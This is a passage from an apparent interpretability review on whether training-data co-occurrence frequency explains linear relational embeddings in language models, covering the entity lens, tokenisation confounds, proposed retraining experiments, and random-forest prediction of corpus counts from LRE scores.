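These estimates are more useful for comparing models. Under the same assumption, the threshold grows with the square of the error, so a threshold 2.2 times as high requires errors only about 1.5 times as large. A model with a seventh of the parameters could plausibly fit each pair that much less accurately. If the argument is right, linearity should also rise gradually rather than jump suddenly.

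Nobody has shown that errors in a transformer's hidden states shrink at this rate, or that a relation's linearity depends on them in this way. Learning one pair in a relation may also help the model learn the others, for example if it learns a general link between countries and capitals. The average count would then matter for a different reason. Lee and colleagues list two open problems: why some features become linear in a given model and layer while others don't, and whether co-occurrence is the only factor, or a cause at all. Their survey covers work that explicitly discusses the linear representation hypothesis, so it could have missed a theory of training that uses other terms.

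## Whether co-occurrence is the best explanation

If frequent co-occurrence makes a relation linear, co-occurrence counts should predict linearity in newer models too, and better than other properties of a relation do. Rohweder and colleagues tested this in 2026 on OLMo-3-7B. Co-occurrence counts predicted linearity only moderately well, and no better than counts of the object alone. A score taken from the model's hidden states did considerably better.

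### How the two studies differ

The 2026 study measured different things from the threshold study, so a lower correlation doesn't by itself mean that frequency matters less.

| | Threshold study (2025) | OLMo 3 study (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with frequency counts | OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B, GPT-J | OLMo-3-7B |
| Relations | 24 factual relations | 28 relations whose subjects are named entities |
| Linearity score | Causality score | Faithfulness |
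| Unit of counting | Training sequence (document for GPT-J) | Document |
| Correlation | Pearson | Spearman |

The choice of score probably matters most. Countries and their currencies, for example, scored far higher on causality than on faithfulness in GPT-J. In OLMo-3-7B their faithfulness was 0.40, slightly below the 0.47 for stars and constellations. Countries and currencies presumably co-occur often, so this relation supports the frequency explanation when scored on causality but counts against it when scored on faithfulness.

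The type of correlation could also lower the figure, because Spearman's coefficient uses only the ranks of the values. If ten very common relations all score between 0.95 and 1.00, Pearson's coefficient treats them as nearly equal, but Spearman's falls if the order of their scores doesn't match the order of their counts. A relationship that levels off near the top, as a threshold implies, can therefore look weaker with Spearman's coefficient.

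The two studies' relations overlap, with some awkward differences. Rohweder and colleagues included three relations about personal names (the birthplace, religion and gender that a name suggests), which belong to the bias category that Merullo and colleagues left out. Two of the three had a faithfulness of 0.97. Rohweder and colleagues also kept the relation between landmarks and their continents, which had a faithfulness of 0.92, although a map that always answered "Antarctica" would do well on it.

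Counting documents instead of sequences probably matters least, since the two counts had a correlation of 0.99 in OLMo's earlier corpus.

### Frequency counts for OLMo 3

Rohweder and colleagues searched OLMo 3's three published training mixes for the literal names of subjects and objects. They didn't include nicknames or limit the distance between the two names. These are the Spearman correlations with faithfulness across the 28 relations:

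| Frequency measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Documents containing the subject | 0.138 |
| Documents containing the object | 0.571 |
| Documents containing both | 0.457 |
| Documents containing both, averaging logarithms | 0.419 |
| Share of the subject's documents that contain the object | 0.449 |
| The same share, pooled over all pairs | 0.550 |
| Share of the object's documents that contain the subject | −0.415 |
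| The same share, pooled over all pairs | −0.145 |

With 28 relations, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.1 to 0.7 for 0.457 and about 0.25 to 0.78 for 0.571, so we can't tell from the data which measure is better. Rohweder and colleagues call these associations exploratory. They note that relations can share subjects and objects, and that they didn't adjust their p-values for testing several measures.

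The correlation for object frequency is almost the same as in the threshold study (0.57 against 0.59), but the correlation for subject frequency dropped from 0.66 to 0.14, and the one for co-occurrence from 0.82 to 0.46. One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that relations with common objects often have an obvious default answer, such as "English" or "United States". A map can match the model on many subjects by producing the default, which raises faithfulness. The default helps much less with an edit that has to switch the answer to a different object.

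The shares in the lower half of the table are hard to interpret because they depend on how common the subject and object are. Suppose 1,000 documents mention Miles Davis, 100,000 mention a trumpet and 500 mention both. The trumpet then appears in 50% of the documents that mention Davis, but Davis appears in only 0.5% of those that mention a trumpet. The first share is 100 times the second because the object's count is 100 times the subject's. So a relation with common objects will tend to have a high first share and a low second one, and some of the shares' predictive power may just come from object frequency again.

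Within a relation, exclusive pairs can be easier to fit. *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports that, for India, Malayalam and Hindi fit a linear country–language map better than English does, because English is associated with many other countries. However, India probably co-occurs more often with English than with Malayalam. The study is preliminary and covers one set of word vectors and two small language models. The pattern was reversed across OLMo 3's relations, which were less faithful when the object's documents often mention the subject.

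None of this directly contradicts the threshold, because relations below it can have linear maps too. If half of them do, the correlation will be modest even though the threshold holds. Rohweder and colleagues didn't look for a count above which faithfulness is reliably high, so their results don't show whether OLMo 3 has a threshold.

### The entity lens

Rohweder and colleagues suspected that linearity depends mainly on how the model represents the subject. By the middle layers, the hidden state for "Russia" contains information that could lead to "Moscow", "vodka" or "Kremlin". If the answer to a question about Russia is prominent there, a simple map should be enough to extract it.

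Their *entity lens* measures this prominence. It keeps only the part of the LRE that depends on the subject. The scaling factor β then no longer matters, because multiplying every token's score by the same number doesn't change their order. It also replaces the relation's prompt with a neutral one, "{} is known for", and uses reference subjects of the same type, such as other countries. There are two versions:

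contrastive lens = mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

non-contrastive lens = mean of Jᵢs

Decoding the result ranks every token in the vocabulary. For each subject, Rohweder and colleagues found the rank of the answer the model gives when asked about the relation. A relation's score is the negative median of the log ranks, so higher is better. The answer typically ranked around third for cities and their countries, and around 30,000th for companies and their chief executives.

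Across the 28 relations, the contrastive score correlated with faithfulness at 0.7355 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.50 to 0.87). Leaving out each type of subject in turn gave correlations between 0.70 and 0.80, so the result isn't due only to the eleven relations about people. The non-contrastive score correlated with faithfulness at 0.765.

The contrastive version removes whatever the subject shares with the reference subjects, which may include the answer. For French speakers, the token "French" had a median rank of 47 when none of the eight reference people spoke French and 665 when all eight did. In the non-contrastive version, the rank stayed between 55 and 82.

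The correlation is impressive, but less surprising than it sounds. The lens and the LRE both multiply the same subject states by averaged derivatives from the same model, and differ mainly in the prompt, so they should agree to some extent. A count of documents has no such overlap with the LRE. The relation also enters the score indirectly, because Rohweder and colleagues look up the answer the model gives when asked about that relation.

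### Results in six other models

The table compares the two lenses with a simpler method, the *logit lens*, which decodes the subject's hidden state directly without any derivatives.

| Model | Contrastive lens | Non-contrastive lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
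| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

GPT-J, one of the models in the threshold study, has the weakest result, 0.4346, slightly below the correlation between co-occurrence counts and faithfulness in OLMo 3. Rohweder and colleagues published frequency counts only for OLMo 3, so nobody knows whether the lens does better than frequency in GPT-J or Pythia, although the training text of both is documented.

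The results also depend on the wording of the neutral prompt. In Qwen3 8B, "{} is known for" gave a correlation of only 0.34. Adding a line break before the subject, which avoided unusually large hidden states at the first position, raised it to 0.66. Correlations with other wordings ranged from 0.24 to 0.73. Rohweder and colleagues added the line break after seeing the low correlation, and also used it for GPT-J, Pythia and the larger Qwen model. The change had a technical reason, but the correlation varies so much with wording that its exact value in those four models deserves less weight.

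### Whether salience replaces frequency

Rohweder and colleagues call the prominence of an answer its *salience*, and favour it as the explanation for linearity. To check whether the lens measures salience, they had the model generate free text about each subject and recorded how often the correct object appeared. The country appeared for 96% of cities, the capital for 29% of countries and the mother for 10% of people. Across 14 relations, these rates correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens placed the correct object among its top five tokens.

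But frequency and salience could both be part of the explanation. A model may readily connect France with Paris because the two appeared together thousands of times in its training text. Frequency would then produce salience, and salience would produce linearity. In that case the lens should predict linearity better than co-occurrence counts do, because it measures something closer to the result. To separate the effects of frequency and salience, you would check whether co-occurrence still predicts faithfulness among relations with similar lens scores. Rohweder and colleagues don't report this comparison.

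They controlled for how common each answer is, and the correlation rose slightly, to 0.755. But they measured this by the probability that the model gives to the answer's first token after ten generic phrases. That probability was barely correlated with faithfulness (−0.11), while the number of documents containing the full answer had a correlation of 0.57. When the answer is someone's mother, the first token is often a common first name, but the full name is rare. So the frequency of the full answer could still explain part of the result.

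The weakest evidence for salience comes from individual facts. Within a relation, subjects with a better lens rank should also have a better LRE rank. The median correlation was only 0.235, and the correlations ranged from −0.40 for people and their universities to 0.66. Rohweder and colleagues blame much of this on flaws in the dataset.

Another experiment supports the idea that much of an LRE's output comes from the subject's state. Rohweder and colleagues split an LRE into its constant vector b, which they call the anchor, and the part that depends on the subject. They then combined the anchor for capitals with the subject part for largest cities, using 22 countries where the two differ, such as Australia and Brazil. This gave the correct capital for 12 countries, as many as the original map, while the anchor alone gave none. So the anchor seems to determine which relation the map decodes,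 while the subject part is largely interchangeable between related relations. When they replaced the subject part with the entity lens, it recovered 7 capitals and 4 largest cities. For athletes and their sports, it got 21 of 24 right, against 22 for the original map.

The same experiment also contains a hint that frequency matters. The map gave the correct capital for seven of the nine countries from the original dataset, but for only five of the 13 that Rohweder and colleagues added, which they describe as rarer in text. For these it sometimes gave the country's own name instead, and for Morocco it gave Paris. With so few countries, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the comparison keeps the relation fixed, unlike comparisons between relations.

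A model can also apply a regular map to a subject with no co-occurrences. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four chat models about invented subjects, such as which country the non-existent "Tedoso Hall" is in. The right response was to say they didn't know. Across 15 relations, the models invented answers more often when the relation was more linear, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. This fits a threshold based on average co-occurrence across a relation, because the examples in a relation seem to give the model something it also uses for subjects it has never encountered. Lu and colleagues had no frequency counts for these models and list frequency as a possible confounder.

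Lu and colleagues fitted each map by regression on three quarters of the pairs and measured how much closer it brought the subject's state to the object's. In their published examples, the score was 0.92 for stars and constellations, 0.92 for products and their makers, 0.94 for landmarks and countries, and 0.62 for companies and chief executives. Stars and products are the two rare relations on which OLMo-7B was accurate without having a good LRE, so they may be linear in a way that can't be detected from eight examples. Alternatively, the regression may simply move every star's state towards the region for constellations in general, without picking out the right one.

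### How many subjects share an answer

*Object cardinality* is the mean number of subjects for each object. It is 1.0 for countries and capitals and 189 for landmarks and continents. A map needs less information when many subjects share an answer, so high cardinality should make faithfulness easier. On its own, cardinality correlated weakly with faithfulness in OLMo 3 (0.355), and the correlation could be chance (p = 0.064). Cardinality is more useful for explaining where the entity lens goes wrong.

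Faithfulness was 29 percentage points higher than the lens predicted for names and genders, and 24 points higher for landmarks and continents. Few people would say that a name is "known for" its gender, but a map with two options can still be right fairly often. Faithfulness was 38 points lower than predicted for people and their fathers, 30 points lower for mothers and 26 points lower for chief executives. These three relations have about one subject per object and hundreds of possible answers.

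Cardinality is a crude measure of this difficulty because it doesn't capture the total number of answers. Countries and capitals also have one subject per object, yet their faithfulness was 0.88. The dataset has only 24 countries, compared with 986 people and their mothers. A relation with few answers is easier for a map to handle, and it is also likely to involve famous things that co-occur often. So the number of answers could account for some of the link between frequency and linearity.

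### Ambiguous names and shared first tokens

Some names in the Relations dataset don't lead the model to the intended subject. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the top token from the lens was "whistlebl", apparently because a Norwegian law firm called Thommessen handles whistleblowing cases. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens produced "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel. The star "rho01 Cnc" led to "machining", since CNC also refers to computerised machine control. Rohweder and colleagues call this *reference competition*. This weakens any analysis of frequency, because the count for the actor doesn't describe the person the model's hidden state represents.

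Both scores count answers that share a first token as the same answer, and such answers are also common. In 6 of the 47 relations in the full dataset, more than 25% of the objects share a first token with another object. The figure is 61% for mothers, 58% for fathers and 45% for universities. OLMo 3 answered "University" for 54 of the 91 people in the university relation.

The most damaging error came from how OLMo 3's tokeniser handles years. It separates the space before a year from the digits, so the first token of every answer was a space, and the two relations about presidents' birth and election years had a faithfulness of 1.00. After Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79. Without this correction, the headline correlation of 0.7355 would have been 0.416. If two relations can change the result that much, any correlation based on a few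 dozen relations is fragile, including the one with co-occurrence.

Rohweder and colleagues also scored each map on every subject in the relation, including the eight they used to fit it and the eight they used as examples in the prompt. This matters most for the smallest relations. In one with 24 countries, those 16 subjects are two thirds of the data. Including them probably raises the scores for countries, which are also among the most frequent subjects.

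### The missing experiment

Linearity in a model can't affect how often two words appear together in its training text, which rules out reverse causation. But neither study retrained a model on text with altered co-occurrence counts, so a third factor could still make a relation both common in the text and linear in the model.

A good test would use invented relations between invented subjects and objects. Researchers would give every relation the same number of subjects and answers, randomly assign each relation a co-occurrence count between, say, 100 and 10,000, and insert sentences stating its facts into an ordinary corpus. They would pretrain several models with different random assignments and measure the causality score at each checkpoint. If frequency causes linearity, scores should rise with the assigned count, since nothing else would differ systematically between relations. Removing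 sequences that contain both a country and its capital would test, on real facts, whether lowering the count lowers the score.

The required amount of text is manageable. A relation with 50 subjects, each paired with its object 2,000 times, needs 100,000 sequences. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted about 818,000 sequences into a corpus of 100 billion tokens and found no loss in general ability.

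Wei and colleagues' project is the closest to this experiment in scale. They pretrained models with one billion and eight billion parameters, with and without inserted texts. The texts included made-up biographies with details such as birthplace, university and occupation, and they randomly chose how often each one appeared, from 0 to 256 times. After 16 copies, the larger model supplied a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the person's name.

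Memorisation depended on the copies' share of the training text as well as their number, and was weaker when the same number of copies appeared in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. When the biographies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the final model had forgotten them. OLMo's linear maps seemed to depend on the absolute count at every stage. They may behave differently from memorised text, or the effect of timing may have been hard to detect in the natural data.

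Wei and colleagues didn't measure linearity, but they released their models and data, so others could measure it. The design isn't ideal for this, because the highest count is 256, far below every reported threshold, and the counts vary between people instead of between relations. Ordinary web text also often links people to their birthplaces, so the models may have a map for that relation before they are trained on any of the inserted biographies.

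Other experiments have varied the training data and measured something else:

- In *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025), researchers trained small models from scratch while varying how often inserted knowledge appeared, and measured memorisation. The runs took more than 2,000 hours on 128 graphics processors, or about 256,000 processor-hours. The whole analysis of OLMo 3 and the six other models took about 35.
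- In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025), researchers continued the pretraining of existing models on fictional facts with very different frequencies and then studied the models' internal circuits.
- In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025), researchers trained models of about 206 million parameters on facts about 1,000 invented families to study how they represent relations. Geometry can therefore be studied in models that are cheap to retrain.
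- Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found that paraphrasing biographies raised the share of facts memorised from 9.7% to 96.6%, according to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026). A test of frequency would have to hold the variety of wording constant.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports a threshold in a controlled experiment, though for a skill instead of a set of facts. The researchers mixed artificial examples of a comparison task into OLMo 2's training text and trained small models on the result. The models first relied on how frequent the entities were, then on their position in the prompt. They learned the correct method only if the examples made up a large enough share of the text. The method emerged after about 2,500 updates when that share was 0.1%, and within the first 1,000 when it was 1%. So a critical amount of data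 can cause a new kind of computation to form. However, this experiment varied the examples' share of the text, while the thresholds for linear maps are counts.

Researchers could probably start with the least compute by using the corpus and models of Gottesman and colleagues. The annotated Wikipedia corpus has only 3.6 billion tokens, so researchers could delete or duplicate the sequences that state a fact and retrain one of the twelve models. Gottesman and colleagues suggest a similar intervention, replacing pronouns and descriptions with explicit names.

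### A second case: the number line

Frequency also seems related to how models represent numbers. Many language models place numbers along a compressed line, with large numbers closer together than they should be. *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models* (Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether the training text could explain the compression.

They counted every integer from 0 to 10,000 in four documented corpora and fitted a power law, in which the count of a number N is proportional to N raised to the power α. If α is −1, the number 1,000 appears a tenth as often as 100. If α is −0.5, it appears about a third as often, so the model is trained on relatively more large numbers. They then took hidden states from nine models trained on these corpora, projected them onto a single line, and estimated how compressed the line was.

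Models whose training text contained relatively more large numbers had less compressed number lines. Models with less compression were also better at judging which of two numbers is larger, so the geometry seems to matter for what the models can do. A number line is a different kind of structure from an LRE, so this result is useful independent evidence that word frequency in the training text is related to a model's geometry.

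Awad and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, a limitation it shares with the research on facts. Their nine models share four corpora, so there are only four values of α. Corpora that differ in the numbers they contain also differ in how much code, science and ordinary web text they include. Training two otherwise identical small models, one of them on text with large numbers added, would test the explanation much better than adding more models trained on the same four corpora.

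## Predicting training-data frequency from measured linearity

Linear structure can be evidence about frequency even if frequency doesn't cause it, provided the correlation between them also holds in models other than the ones in which researchers found it. Merullo and colleagues tested this with a *regression*, a statistical model that takes several measurements of a fact inside a language model and predicts how often the fact's terms occur in the training text.

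The co-occurrence threshold alone is of little use for predicting training-data frequency, because rarer relations can also have linear maps and because someone curious about a training corpus usually wants to know about particular terms, not a relation's average. Merullo and colleagues ran their regression on individual subject–object pairs and predicted two counts separately. The *object count* is the number of times a term such as "The Beatles" appears, and the *pair count* is the number of times "John Lennon" and "The Beatles" appear together.

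### What goes into the regression

The full version uses six inputs for each pair:

| Input | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Log probability | How likely the model finds the right answer after a few worked examples |
| Accuracy | How often the model answers correctly over five trials |
| Faithfulness | How often the LRE's top token matches the model's |
| LRE answer probability | The log probability that the LRE gives to the right answer |
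| Causality | The ordinary editing score |
| Hard causality | How often an edit makes the new object the model's top prediction |

Merullo and colleagues also ran the regression on only the first two inputs, which come from the model's ordinary output. They expected a model to be more confident about terms common in its training text. If all the inputs together predict frequency better than these two, the four LRE scores must contain information that the model's confidence lacks.

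Confidence is a doubtful guide to frequency, because models answer many rare facts correctly, such as the constellations of stars.

A more demanding baseline would have been the object's probability when the prompt contains no subject. "English" is a more likely continuation than "Boötes" for many sentences. Without this baseline, it's unclear how much the regression's success at predicting object counts depends on linear maps.

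The regression is a *random forest* of 100 decision trees. Each tree sorts the pairs with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether hard causality is above 0.6 and then whether faithfulness is above 0.5. For a new pair, the tree predicts the average count of the training pairs with the same answers, and the forest averages the predictions of all 100 trees. The forest can therefore fit irregular patterns that a straight line would miss, but it can't predict a count outside the range of its training examples.

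Merullo and colleagues did not include a pair's relation in the forest's inputs, but the forest could still exploit it indirectly, because terms within one relation tend to have similar frequencies. For example, a forest trained on most of the country–language pairs could learn to recognise that relation by its typical scores, then predict a typical count for a language. To prevent this, they held out one whole relation at a time, trained on the other 23, and tested on the held-out one, with none of its objects appearing in the training set. They repeated this with four random seeds, which comes to 96 forests for each target and set of inputs if they ran every combination.

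Holding out one relation can be a lenient test, because similar relations may stay in the training set. When the currencies of countries are held out, for example, the capitals, largest cities and languages of the same countries remain. Merullo and colleagues noticed that predictions were better for relations similar to those in the training set, and they cite the country relations as an example. Holding out every country relation at once would better simulate a new subject area.

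The training set also excludes pairs whose count is zero or one, so the forest has no examples of terms missing from the corpus.

### How loose the accuracy measure is

Predicting exact counts is too difficult, so Merullo and colleagues report *within-magnitude accuracy*, the share of predictions within a factor of ten of the true count. If a name occurs 27,094 times, any prediction between about 2,700 and 271,000 counts as correct.

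A prediction counts as correct if it is within a factor of ten of the true count, so the highest acceptable prediction is a hundred times the lowest. Merullo and colleagues' published example predictions run from 59 to about three million, and the acceptable window covers more than two fifths of that range on a logarithmic scale. An estimate of 2,000 co-occurrences would count as correct whether the true count was 200 or 20,000, so it wouldn't establish whether a relation is above or below OLMo-7B's threshold.

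The window is so wide that a method with no information about a term can still be right quite often. Merullo and colleagues therefore compared the forest with two simple guesses: the average frequency in the training set and a frequency drawn at random from it.

The measure also treats every miss alike, whether the prediction is off by 11 times or by 1,000 times. The mean absolute error is more informative about the size of the misses. Merullo and colleagues give it in natural logarithms, and raising e to that number converts it into a factor:

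| Target | All six inputs | Log probability and accuracy only |
|---|---|---|
| Object count | 2.1, or about 8 times | 4.2, or about 67 times |
| Pair count | 1.9, or about 7 times | 2.3, or about 10 times |

These factors are averages on a logarithmic scale, so an individual prediction can be much better or worse. For example, a prediction off by a factor of 2 and another off by a factor of 32 average to a factor of 8.

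### Results within OLMo-7B

For object counts in OLMo-7B, the forest with all six inputs predicted within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. Given only log probability and accuracy, it did only slightly better than guessing the average or a random frequency. Merullo and colleagues report a gain of about 30% from adding the LRE scores, presumably meaning percentage points. This gain is the best evidence in their study that measured linearity contains information about the training text.

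The LRE scores did not clearly improve predictions of pair counts. The random forest did better than always guessing the average, but by less than one standard deviation. Merullo and colleagues concluded that pair counts are probably too hard to predict from these inputs.

The forest predicts pair counts about as poorly as guessing the average would. Its error is smaller for pairs (a factor of about 7) than for objects (a factor of about 8), but pair counts are also closer together. Guessing the average is within a factor of ten for about 60% to 70% of pairs. If the logarithms of the counts are roughly normal, 68% of them lie within one standard deviation of the mean, so one standard deviation is about a factor of ten. The average distance from the mean is then about 0.8 standard deviations, or 1.8 in natural logarithms, which is close to the forest's error of 1.9.

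The forest fails on pair counts even though pair count was the best predictor of causality across relations. That result compares the averages of whole relations, while the forest has to predict counts for individual pairs. Once a relation has a good linear map, the map can work for obscure subjects as well as famous ones. The scores for a country that rarely appears with its capital may then be too similar to those for France for the forest to tell the two apart.

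The same reasoning suggests another explanation for the success on object counts. Object frequency varies greatly between relations, since the names of languages and countries are very common and the names of people's mothers mostly are not. A random forest could reach decent accuracy by identifying the kind of relation and guessing a typical count for it. Merullo and colleagues could check this by reporting how well the predictions rank the objects *within* each held-out relation. Their results are averaged over relations, which can't separate the two explanations.

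### Which inputs matter

Merullo and colleagues used a *permutation test* to find out which inputs the forest relies on. The test shuffles one input's values among the held-out pairs and measures how far accuracy falls. If accuracy barely changes, the forest relies little on that input.

Shuffling one input can give misleading results when another input carries the same information, because the other input stays intact. Faithfulness and LRE answer probability had a correlation of 0.73 in OLMo-7B and 0.76 in GPT-J. For this test only, Merullo and colleagues merged the two measures into a single number that preserved 89% of their variation.

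Shuffling hard causality lowered the accuracy on object counts by about 15 percentage points, far more than shuffling any other input. The merged faithfulness score came second, at about 5 points. The chart by Merullo and colleagues seems to order the inputs by importance, which would make ordinary causality the least important, although that score defines the co-occurrence threshold. But ordinary and hard causality had a correlation of 0.58 in OLMo-7B, and the researchers didn't merge them, so the test may understate the importance of both.

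The hard causality test requires the object to become more probable than every other token in the vocabulary. This is probably easier for words the model produces readily, and models tend to produce common words readily, which may be why hard causality in particular is related to how common the object is. If so, the score partly measures the object's own frequency. Rohweder and colleagues found that in OLMo 3, the probability of an answer's first token without the subject was almost unrelated to faithfulness, but they didn't measure causality.

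### From one model to another

Merullo and colleagues trained the random forest on the final checkpoint of OLMo-7B and tested it on GPT-J, then did the reverse. Training the regression requires the true counts, so it is useful for models with undisclosed training data only if it works on models it was not trained on.

OLMo-7B was trained on about five times as much text as GPT-J, so a term that makes up the same share of both corpora would appear about five times as often in OLMo's. To correct for this, Merullo and colleagues scaled by the ratio of the two corpus sizes, which requires knowing both.

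These are the within-magnitude accuracies, with the spread that they report for each:

| Target and direction | All six inputs | Log probability and accuracy only | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object count, trained on OLMo, tested on GPT-J | 0.65 ± 0.12 | 0.42 ± 0.10 | 0.31 ± 0.15 |
| Object count, trained on GPT-J, tested on OLMo | 0.49 ± 0.12 | 0.41 ± 0.09 | 0.41 ± 0.17 |
| Pair count, trained on OLMo, tested on GPT-J | 0.76 ± 0.12 | 0.66 ± 0.09 | 0.57 ± 0.15 |
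| Pair count, trained on GPT-J, tested on OLMo | 0.68 ± 0.08 | 0.60 ± 0.07 | 0.67 ± 0.16 |

The first row shows the strongest result. The forest's predictions are within a factor of ten of the true frequency about twice as often as a guess at the average, and the two ranges don't overlap. Its accuracy is only about five percentage points below the 70% it reached within OLMo-7B, but about a third of its predictions are off by more than a factor of ten.

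In the opposite direction, the forest's lead on object counts shrinks from 34 points to 8, well within the spread. Merullo and colleagues describe the regression as transferring well, but this is true only when they train it on OLMo-7B, and they don't explain the asymmetry. With only one pair of models, we can't know whether a third model's results would look more like the first row or the second.

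The forest beats guessing the average by 34 points for objects and by 19 points for pairs. Its accuracy on pair counts, 0.76, is the highest in the table, but guessing the average already scores 0.57 there. In the last row, the forest beats guessing the average by one point, and without the LRE scores it does worse than guessing the average.

The size of the gains also depends on how Merullo and colleagues calculated the baseline. If they used the average count from the training model without scaling it to the other corpus, the baseline would be about five times too high for GPT-J and five times too low for OLMo. Some of the forest's lead would then come from the scaling rather than the LRE scores. They describe scaling the forest's predictions but don't mention scaling the baseline.

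They write that predicting either kind of count "using LREs alone is barely better than the baseline". This is too pessimistic for the first row of the table, and it hardly fits the third. "Alone" may refer to a version without log probability and accuracy, which the table doesn't include. More likely, they meant the sentence to cover only pair counts, since they then call "this task" much harder than predicting the object alone.

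The two abstracts also differ in tone. The ICLR abstract claims "low error" on a different model. The abstract of the workshop version, *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*, says the regression can "noisily predict" frequency and calls the signal "weak but significant". The workshop wording is more accurate, because the predictions are off by more than a factor of ten for a third of objects in the better direction and for half in the other.

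### Where the predictions go wrong

Merullo and colleagues give several object counts that a forest trained on OLMo-7B predicted for GPT-J:

| Subject | Object | Predicted | True | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menangle Park | Australia | 2,986,989 | 3,582,602 | 1.2 times too low |
| Brazil | Portuguese | 845,406 | 561,005 | 1.5 times too high |
| Will Smith | Caroline Bright | 59 | 48 | 1.2 times too high |
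| Arcturus | Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 | 346 times too high |
| Prince William | Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 | 4.7 times too low |
| Prince Harry | Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 | 207 times too low |

The accurate predictions span a wide range of frequencies. Australia appears about 75,000 times as often as Caroline Bright, Will Smith's mother, and the random forest predicted both frequencies to within about 20%, so it does not simply predict a mid-range value every time.

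Merullo and colleagues show three more predictions on their conference poster. For Emma Watson's university, the forest predicted 57,867 occurrences of "Brown University", and the actual count was 80,660. For India's currency, it predicted 68,523 for "Rupee", against 36,055. For Nvidia's chief executive, it predicted 575 for "Jensen Huang", against 1,603. All three are within a factor of three, much closer than the average error of about a factor of eight. Posters usually show a method's successes, and the table in the paper is a more balanced selection.

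**Arcturus and Boötes.** Merullo and colleagues say that stars and constellations transfer especially badly and suggest low frequency as a possible reason. Low frequency can't be the whole reason, because the prediction for Caroline Bright was excellent even though she is far rarer than Boötes. A forest's prediction is an average over training pairs with similar scores, so the scores for Arcturus must have resembled those of pairs with very common objects, such as countries. Arcturus is one of the best-known stars, and GPT-J's linear map may work unusually well for it. If so, the forest predicted a common object because the map was good, which was wrong because a rare relation can also have a map that works, at least for some subjects.

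The count for Boötes may be a little low because many texts spell the name "Bootes", but this could hardly explain a factor of 346.

**William and Harry.** Both princes have the same mother, so the true object count is 27,094 in both cases, but the two predictions differ by a factor of about 44. By the factor-of-ten standard, the prediction for William succeeds and the one for Harry fails. The difference comes entirely from the inputs, which Merullo and colleagues measured once with William as the subject and once with Harry. They conclude that the choice of subjects affects the predictions.

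Combining the predictions from several subjects that share an object doesn't help much for Princess Diana. The geometric mean of 5,826 and 131 is about 874, which is still 31 times too low. More subjects would give a steadier estimate, but the Relations dataset contains almost as many mothers as people, so nearly every mother has just one subject. Countries and languages have many subjects each, but the forest already tends to do well on them. Combining subjects also can't correct an error they all share, as might happen if every bright star in Boötes had a good map.

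Another source of error is that the LRE scores cover only the object's first token, while the count is for the full name. For Princess Diana, the first token is probably "Princess", which also begins the names of many other people. Many universities have names that begin with "University", so the forest may get nearly identical scores for a famous one and an obscure one, and fail to detect a hundredfold difference in the frequency of their full names. "Brown University" starts with a more distinctive word, which may be part of why it works as an example. Rohweder and colleagues recommend that future evaluations score complete answers, which would probably help here too.

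### Adding information from the tokeniser

Merullo and colleagues suggest improving the predictions with features from the model's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. Developers usually build its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text, so frequent tokens form early and get low ID numbers. A token's ID number is therefore a rough guide to its frequency.

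*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) fits a curve from token numbers to token frequencies, with upper and lower bounds, and uses it to estimate how common certain polluted Chinese tokens were in training text. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) extends the idea to arbitrary tokens.

Unlike the forest, this method needs no hidden states, worked examples or fact triples. But it estimates counts only for single tokens, so it can't directly give one for a name of several tokens, such as "Princess Diana". Its estimates also reflect the text used to build the tokeniser, which may differ from the pretraining corpus. Giving the forest the token number as an extra input might have prevented the worst mistake in the table, since a constellation with 2,817 occurrences is unlikely to have its own token, while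 a word with nearly a million very likely would.

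## Applying the method to models with undisclosed training data

Merullo and colleagues don't set out a procedure for checking whether a developer trained a closed-data model on a particular domain, such as Java code, but the steps follow from how they tested their regression on GPT-J:

1. Choose relations whose objects belong to the domain, with a few dozen subject–object pairs for each. Fitting a map takes eight pairs, and the rest test it.
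2. Fit an LRE for each relation on the closed-data model, searching over layers, ranks and values of β, and record the six scores for every pair.
3. Compute the same scores on an open-data model for relations with known counts, and train a random forest to predict the counts.
4. Run the forest on the closed-data model's scores.
5. Multiply each prediction by the ratio of the two models' training tokens.

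Choosing suitable relations is hard. If the relation links Java classes to their packages, almost every answer will share a first token, because most of the package names begin with "java". Linking classes to the interfaces they implement (ArrayList to List, HashMap to Map) avoids this problem, but "List" and "Map" are ordinary words, so you couldn't learn much about Java from how often they occur. The best objects are names that rarely occur outside text about Java, but tokenisers tend to split such names into common fragments. The forest also predicts better for relations similar to the ones it trained on, and the Relations dataset has none about code.

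### Rescaling by training tokens

The last step is a single multiplication:

estimated count = forest's prediction × (closed-data model's training tokens ÷ open-data model's training tokens)

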